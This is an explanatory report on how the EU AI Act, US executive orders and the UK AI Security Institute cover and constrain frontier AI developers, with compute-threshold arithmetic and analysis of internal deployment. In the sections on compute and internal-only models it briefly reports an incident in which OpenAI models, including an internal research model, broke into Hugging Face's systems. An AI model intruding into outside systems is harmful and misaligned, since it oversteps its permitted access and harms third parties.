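# The EU AI Act, US executive orders and the UK AI Security Institute: what they require and how far they have constrained AI developers

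## Three kinds of government instrument and what it means to constrain a developer

Between 2023 and 2026 the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each set up ways to oversee the most capable AI models. The EU passed a statute, the AI Act. The US federal government has acted mainly through executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. The UK founded a testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and gave it scientists and computing power but no authority over companies. Much of the AI Act concerns everyday uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One part of the Act, parts of the US orders and most of AISI's work concern frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

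### The path of a model

A frontier model usually goes through training, internal use, testing, limited release and general release, though the stages overlap.

Developers start training with small experimental runs. They then pre-train the model in a single very large run on a huge amount of data, which gives it its general abilities, and afterwards fine-tune it for particular purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of the large run and treat anything the developer does to the model afterwards as part of that lifecycle, not as a new model. The developer has to reserve computing capacity before the large run begins, so it knows early on roughly how large the model will be.

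Staff often start using a model well before customers do, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it. Staff can use a model to help with legal or personnel work. They can also have it design and train its successors, which is the use that worries safety researchers most.

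Testing for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons, happens before, during and after internal use. Developers do most of it, and government bodies do some. These bodies include AISI in Britain and CAISI in America, a Commerce Department centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute and that the department renamed again in autumn 2026. Internal use also serves as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed, after which the company paused access.

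A developer may next give the model to a few trusted customers. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in April 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The developer may then release the model generally, so that anyone can pay for it or download it. Under EU law, a developer "places a model on the market" when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free, and most of its EU duties depend on this step.

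A government could step in at any of these points. It could demand notice of a training run or forbid one, inspect how a company uses a model internally, examine the model before trusted customers get it, set conditions for general release, or order a model withdrawn afterwards. Governments have picked different points. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, once the developer can foresee that the model will cross a threshold of training compute (the total arithmetic used in training). President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), focuses on a later period of up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model.

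The law is least clear at the stage of internal use. California's frontier AI statute, S.B. 53, expressly covers it. The AI Act does not expressly cover it, and Pistillo calls the matter an open question. The textual case that the Act applies is decent, because the Act covers providers "putting into service" an AI system and defines that phrase to include supply for the provider's "own use in the Union". But this wording is about systems, meaning a model plus an interface and other components, and applying it to the model itself requires further argument. The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research reads this exclusion as covering only the time before any deployment, including internal deployment.

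Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), exempts a company's own model from the model duties when the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's stricter class for the most advanced models, should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a frontier developer can't count on the exemption. This supports the view that the Act covers internal use but doesn't settle the question, because the Act's article on scope refers to providers that place general-purpose models on the market, and a model that never leaves the company has arguably not been placed there. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

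### What each instrument can compel

The AI Act is an EU regulation, the strongest of the three forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to write it into their own law (EU-OSHA, 2024). The Act binds companies wherever they have their headquarters. A developer in San Francisco that offers a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products) in the EU has to appoint a representative there. The Commission alone enforces the rules on these models, and it can fine the developer. A company can escape most of the duties by keeping a model off the EU market, subject to the unsettled question about internal use. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they explain how it will interpret the Act when enforcing it.

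An American executive order is addressed to officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. In the standard example of an order without such a basis, President Truman told the Secretary of Commerce during the Korean War to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it.

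So when an executive order does bind a company, it normally relies on a statute. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets a president prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic. President Biden used it for AI in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers, including reports on planned training runs. Its use for this purpose is disputable. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the Act does not allow it, because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises and Biden was turning it into a general power to regulate AI.

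Order 14409 does not compel developers to do anything. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part. A later president can also revoke an executive order with a signature. The US government can still constrain developers through statutes, and in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict access to models that Anthropic had already released to some customers.

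The British arrangement has the least legal force. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff and what it calls "priority access to top models", but companies grant that access, and no statute lets the institute demand it. The institute can do research and report its findings to the developer, ministers or the public, but it cannot fine a developer or delay a release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the UK as having chosen to set up an institute to monitor risks and not to regulate frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so by July 2025, when the paper was written.

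### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The Code of Practice in the table is a voluntary guide to meeting the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its date comes from *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a client note by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The AI Omnibus, also in the table, is formally the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It amended the Act and postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's other dates come from the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its overview page, *AI Act*.

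| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founds its AI Safety Institute | Ritchie and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | CSIS |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
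| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first prohibitions begin to apply | European Commission |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute | CSIS |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice | Paul, Weiss |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
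| September 2025 | California enacts S.B. 53 | CSIS |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York enacts its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act | CSIS |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives Mythos a restricted release | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | A US export control directive bars non-citizens from Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model | CSIS |
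| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts the AI Omnibus | European Parliament and Council of the European Union |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the AI Act starts | European Commission |
| December 2026 | The Omnibus's new ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, takes effect | European Commission |

### What counts as a constraint

In this report, a framework constrains a developer if the developer does something it would not have done without the framework. This is a stricter standard than compliance. A company that already publishes its test results complies with a new law requiring it to publish them, but the law has not constrained it.

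Rules can constrain a developer at four levels, from shallowest to deepest: disclosure, procedure, release and training. Suppose an imaginary developer, Corvane, has always tested its models for help with biological weapons and kept the results to itself. A rule that makes it publish them constrains disclosure but doesn't change the model or the launch date. A rule constrains procedure if it makes Corvane bring in outside experts to attack the model before launch, a step it would otherwise have skipped to save money. If the experts find nothing, the public still gets the same model on the same day. A rule constrains release if Corvane delays a March launch until May because a regulator wants a hacking weakness fixed first, or if it doesn't launch in one country. A rule constrains training if it makes Corvane drop a planned training run or remove virology papers from the training data, so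 that the model is different or doesn't exist.

A framework can have an effect at one level and not at another. It might have a large effect on what companies publish and none on what they train, and asking only whether regulation works would miss that difference.

### Why attribution is hard

The definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. One difficulty is that developers also restrain themselves through safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they'll do if they find them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. That version came some months before EU duties on such models began. Companies also act on these policies, or at least on their own judgement.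 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's non-profit mission, quotes testimony from the chair of OpenAI's safety committee that the committee had twice formally requested delays of models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold. A late model or an interrupted run is therefore weak evidence of legal constraint unless something ties it to a law.

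But company policies may not be entirely voluntary. According to eWeek, OpenAI's original framework was largely written in December 2023, within weeks of Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. OpenAI might or might not have written the same document without government attention. Industry practice also influences law. CSIS found that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice, and a law modelled on what companies already do will have high compliance and little effect.

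Several laws also act on developers at once. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit both California's S.B. 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and sets out a single process for models that fall under either law. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation". This overlap complicates the definition of constraint. If either S.B. 53 or the AI Act would have been enough by itself to produce the document, removing only one of them would have changed nothing, but without both there might be no document. It is therefore sensible to ask what the laws did jointly as well as singly, and to accept that the credit sometimes can't be divided between them.

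Timing also makes a rule's effect hard to measure, because companies can change their conduct before anyone enforces the rule, or even before it exists. EU duties on general-purpose models applied for a full year before enforcement started, and OpenAI published its governance framework during that year. Comparing conduct just before and just after August 2026 would miss any changes companies had already made. The threat of a rule can have the same effect. In spring 2026, CSIS reports, a senior White House official said the administration was considering an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June was voluntary, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had meanwhile joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models before release. They may have wanted the testing, and they may also have wanted to avoid a compulsory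 rule.

Some evidence is stronger than timing, such as a developer naming a law as its reason or treating the same model differently in places with different rules. If Corvane launched a model in America in March and in Europe in June, the delay would be worth explaining, though the cause might be European data protection law rather than the AI Act.

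## How each framework decides which models it covers

The EU, the US and the UK differ widely in how they determine which models to cover. The EU uses the amount of computation that goes into training, with exceptions both above and below its thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order also used training computation, but its threshold was ten times higher than the one for the EU's stricter class. President Trump's 2026 order covers models based on their hacking ability, measured against a classified standard, regardless of their size. Britain has no coverage test, and AISI examines whichever models companies agree to show it.

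### The EU test

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard for a developer to check, so the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt.

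The figure of 10²³ comes from the guidelines, not the Act. The Commission worked it out from recital 98, which counts a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained on a large amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission explains in a footnote that its original examples below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these examples did not represent the models the Act should cover.

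The compute threshold is a rule of thumb and does not apply when it would misclassify a model. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training compute is below the threshold.

The stricter class has a firmer legal basis because the Act itself sets the compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can adjust this number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal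 Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria as postponed.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. The developer should believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total, because later training adds to it.

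Article 52(2) lets the developer try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The developer bears the burden of proof. Useful evidence includes benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties for systemic-risk models, not as a reason to be exempt from them. Those duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only when it tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. The standard also changes over time, because models are compared with the most advanced ones. If a model passes 10²⁵ operations long after others have gone much further, its developer has a better chance of rebutting the presumption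 than it would have had with the same model two years earlier.

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as belonging to the stricter class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give the required notification, and can fine the developer.

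Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own from scratch, as a Commission spokesperson observed in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Act's preamble recognises that modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company has to notify the Commission. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third.

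Open-source developers get a limited exemption under Articles 53(2) and 54(6). They do not have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies building on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, and a developer that charges for access does not qualify either. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

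### Working out a model's compute

For an ordinary large language model, the guidelines offer an approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model needs about two to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Developers can instead calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved.

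Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but well under half the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order. The EU therefore presumes that the model belongs in its strictest class, while the US reporting rule would not have covered it. Anyone can download the model's parameters, but the EU's open-source exemption does not apply to a model of this size.

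Suppose that Corvane, the imaginary developer, trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training uses 1.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which is below both the EU threshold for systemic risk and the American one, but the model still counts as general-purpose under EU rules. The table adds two real but unnamed models from the guidelines' annex.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Result |
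|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below every line |
| Annex model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | EU general-purpose |
| Corvane's model | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | EU general-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk; below the 2023 US line |

Model C has a sixth of model A's parameters but exceeds the threshold, while A does not, because C's developer trained it on eleven times as much text. A rule based on parameters alone would have ranked A above C.

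The one-third rule allows a lot of further training before a company that modifies a model becomes a regulated provider. By the same arithmetic, a law firm that trains Corvane's model on another 50 billion tokens of legal documents uses 9 × 10²¹ operations, half of one per cent of the original. To pass the limit of 6 × 10²³, it would need to train on more than 3 trillion tokens. But if Corvane keeps its compute secret and the law firm can't estimate it, the guidelines lower the limit to a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², so the firm would become a regulated provider after much less training.

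The guidelines count compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total. Compute used for evaluations and failed experiments doesn't count.

### The American tests

Executive Order 14110 applied its reporting duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds were interim, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace them. California's S.B. 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

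Trump's Order 14409, as published on the White House website, instructs agencies to build a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but gives no number for it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale as an example of these capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for a determination while its model is still in development.

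The voluntary part of the scheme begins after this decision. A developer can refuse to hand over a covered model for review, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result, because the order requires agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in the article that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. His complaint is fair, but the order attaches no duty to the label, so the label would do a developer real harm only if officials used it for another purpose.

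The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard independently while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, so the benchmark could stay secret.

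A test of hacking ability catches a small model that is very good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. But it misses a model that is poor at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens. The test also makes the order's effects hard to trace. Outsiders can estimate whether a model's training compute passed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but they can't tell which models the NSA has designated unless someone discloses it.

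### How well compute tracks capability

The best recent evidence against compute thresholds comes from Anthropic. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December 2026, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). The figure includes training after pre-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

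So a model can be at the frontier and still fall below the threshold in Biden's order and S.B. 53. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He also said that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of that AI model-sharing platform in July 2026, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on 10²⁶ alone. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects that change to bring more Claude models under regulation and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That is a reason to take the recommendation seriously. The disclosure undermines the American threshold much more than the EU's, which is already 10²⁵.

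As training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed line, even a lower one. Nesov's guesswork illustrates the problem. If Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and methods found since then are three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶. The EU's counting rules don't correct for this, because they leave out the exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. They also leave out the compute used for the "parent" in distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can gain a good deal of the parent's ability while its own total stays low.

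David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the proposed 10²⁵ threshold is too low. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objects that it would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, since it is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models. The concern about small developers is reasonable, but he overstates the gap. If frontier Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold.

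The main advantage of measuring compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, while a capability test requires a model. A regulator that wants warning of a dangerous model may find an approximate number months ahead more useful than an exact test score the week before release. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but uses it because it considers it infeasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose.

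Kaplan discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use limits based partly on loss to pace their own work. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. But it doesn't capture what models learn later through reinforcement learning, including how to write code and solve science problems.

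The EU's design handles these errors better than a threshold alone would. The threshold gives early warning, developers can use rebuttal to get a large but mediocre model exempted, and the Commission can designate a small but highly capable one. But the Commission must first notice such a model, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold.

### Models used only inside the company

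A compute threshold also doesn't determine whether the Act covers a model that no customer uses. The Hugging Face incident made this question pressing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope.

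The case for excluding models that a company uses only internally rests on the Act's definitions. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and a company whose own researchers use a model has not supplied it to anyone in the ordinary sense. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* fits this reading, since it describes the duty to notify as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

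Those who think the Act does apply start from its wording on systems that a company puts into service for its own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that deploying a system internally also brings the general-purpose model inside it under the Act. The paper interprets the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, so a model that does research but also writes code for the company's products would not be exempt. Recital 97's statement that the duties should always apply to models with systemic risk is the clearest wording in favour of coverage, but recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles and can't create new duties.

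The Commission takes a middle position. Its guidelines restate the recital's exemption for internal processes as a test of which internal uses are covered. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is "essential" to what the company offers others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Whether this covers a model that helps to build its successor depends on how "essential" is interpreted. If an internal model writes most of the code for the next commercial model, it would be hard to argue that this use is not essential. But the developer could respond that customers are buying the successor, and that its staff in California are not using anything on the Union market.

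The guidelines define a model's lifecycle broadly, to include all later training, and this may matter more in practice. If an internal research model is a further-trained version of one already on sale in the EU, then on the Commission's reading it is the same model and is already covered. The hard case is therefore limited to a model from a separate pre-training run that staff outside the EU use only for research and that the company never sells. For that model, the definitions favour the developer, and the argument for coverage rests mostly on a recital.

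## What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on uses of AI govern which AI products a company may sell and on what conditions. Its rules on general-purpose models apply regardless of how customers use the models. A frontier developer that sells a chatbot has to follow both sets of rules, because the chatbot is an AI product built on a general-purpose model.

### Rules on uses of AI

The Act bans some uses of AI. The European Commission counts nine bans, including one on social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and treating some of them worse because of the score. Eight have applied since February 2025, and the ninth applies from 2 December 2026.

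Other uses, such as sorting CVs, are legal but "high-risk", because a faulty or biased system could seriously harm someone. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data and keep technical documentation, among other duties.

For chatbots and synthetic content, the Act mainly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, companies that offer chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must put a machine-readable mark in the output, such as an invisible watermark. Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing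 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This code is separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency | A chatbot that must disclose that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | An older image generator | 2 December 2026 |
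| Ban added by the AI Omnibus | A "nudification" app | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | CV-sorting software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

### The AI Omnibus and the argument over delay

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026 to uses such as CV-sorting, and from August 2027 to AI inside regulated products. The AI Omnibus postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun.

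In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months. The final law sets fixed dates instead, and for CV-sorting the date is the full 16 months after the original one. This gives companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready early.

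The industry case for delay centres on those standards. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into a technical specification, and the law presumes that a company following the specification complies. Without one, a firm that makes CV-sorting software must work out what the Act's data quality requirements mean in practice, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union say that both the standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

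The lateness is documented, but the evidence on costs is weaker. The European Commission relied on a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" in which interested parties described their experience, and a panel of small and medium-sized businesses. These are good ways to find out what worries companies but poor ways to measure what compliance would cost them. The recitals of the final law give no figure.

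Digital-rights groups opposed the delay. The case for their position is that the delay leaves people without the protection the high-risk rules were meant to give them. Someone whom a biased program rejects for a job in early 2027 has to rely on older laws, and the Commission's own overview of the Act calls the protection from existing legislation "insufficient", giving hiring decisions as an example. Public authorities and standards bodies were late, but job applicants bear some of the consequences. This argument rests on the law's purpose and wording rather than a count of people harmed.

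The Act's grace period strengthens the case against delay. A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. Delaying the rules by 16 months therefore leaves people unprotected for that time and also adds 16 months' worth of products that can stay outside the rules after they start. The companies' complaint about missing standards justified some delay, but not leaving those products out for good. Parliament and the Council could have postponed the rules and still required every product to meet them once the standards existed.

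The Omnibus loosened a few other rules on uses. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus also moved machinery largely out of the Act and into machinery law. It did not change the start dates of the duties on general-purpose models. The delay indirectly benefits frontier developers, however, because it postpones a duty on companies that supply models for use in high-risk systems. These companies will have to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and technical access they will provide.

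The new bans affect frontier developers more directly because some of them sell image generators. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The investigation concerned the Grok tool and began after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform.

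Under the Omnibus, a company may not sell an AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if the supplier has not installed reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. Possible safeguards listed in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering the output. The ban could therefore change how a developer trains a model, but a developer can also try to comply with filters alone. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop companies from building the underlying capability.

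The ban on non-consensual images covers only realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexual activity. It does not cover a photograph edited to show a colleague in swimwear, even if the colleague finds it humiliating. Other laws may apply to such an image.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the Act gives developers of all general-purpose models four main duties, which are set out in the European Commission's online copy of the provision as amended (*Article 53*). The duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, while developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. Corvane, the imaginary developer, would have to do the following for its 30-billion-parameter model.

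Corvane has to write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It doesn't have to send this to anyone unless national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model developers, ask for it.

Corvane must also give information to companies that build products on its model. A firm making a medical chatbot, for example, needs to know how often the model invents facts and what kinds of question it handles badly. Corvane can protect its trade secrets, but it must give the firm enough information to understand the model's limits and meet its own duties under the Act.

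The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets copyright holders reserve their work from automated text and data mining, and the developer has to identify and respect those reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. If a newspaper has marked its website as off limits, Corvane's data-collecting software should skip it. Of the four duties, this one could most directly change a model, because the model can't learn from text that Corvane doesn't collect.

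Finally, Corvane must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template. The Act does not require it to publish the other documents. People outside government will therefore mostly have to judge what Article 53 has changed from these summaries.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties to these for developers of models in the stricter class. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

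The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or the harm they could do, and can spread widely through the products that use them. But Article 55 doesn't say how dangerous a model may be, which tests are enough, or how many days count as undue delay, so under a lenient reading a developer could comply with very little work.

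The Code of Practice fills many of these gaps. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and the transparency chapter is built around a form that developers fill in. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. It sets out ten commitments, followed by detailed appendices on testing and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

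### One model's path through the Code

Suppose Corvane has signed the Code and is about to train a much larger model, Petrel. It has notified the Commission that Petrel will cross the threshold for systemic risk.

Corvane must approve a safety framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must explain when Corvane will test the model, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable, and who in the company is responsible. It must also say when Corvane expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has now, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed.

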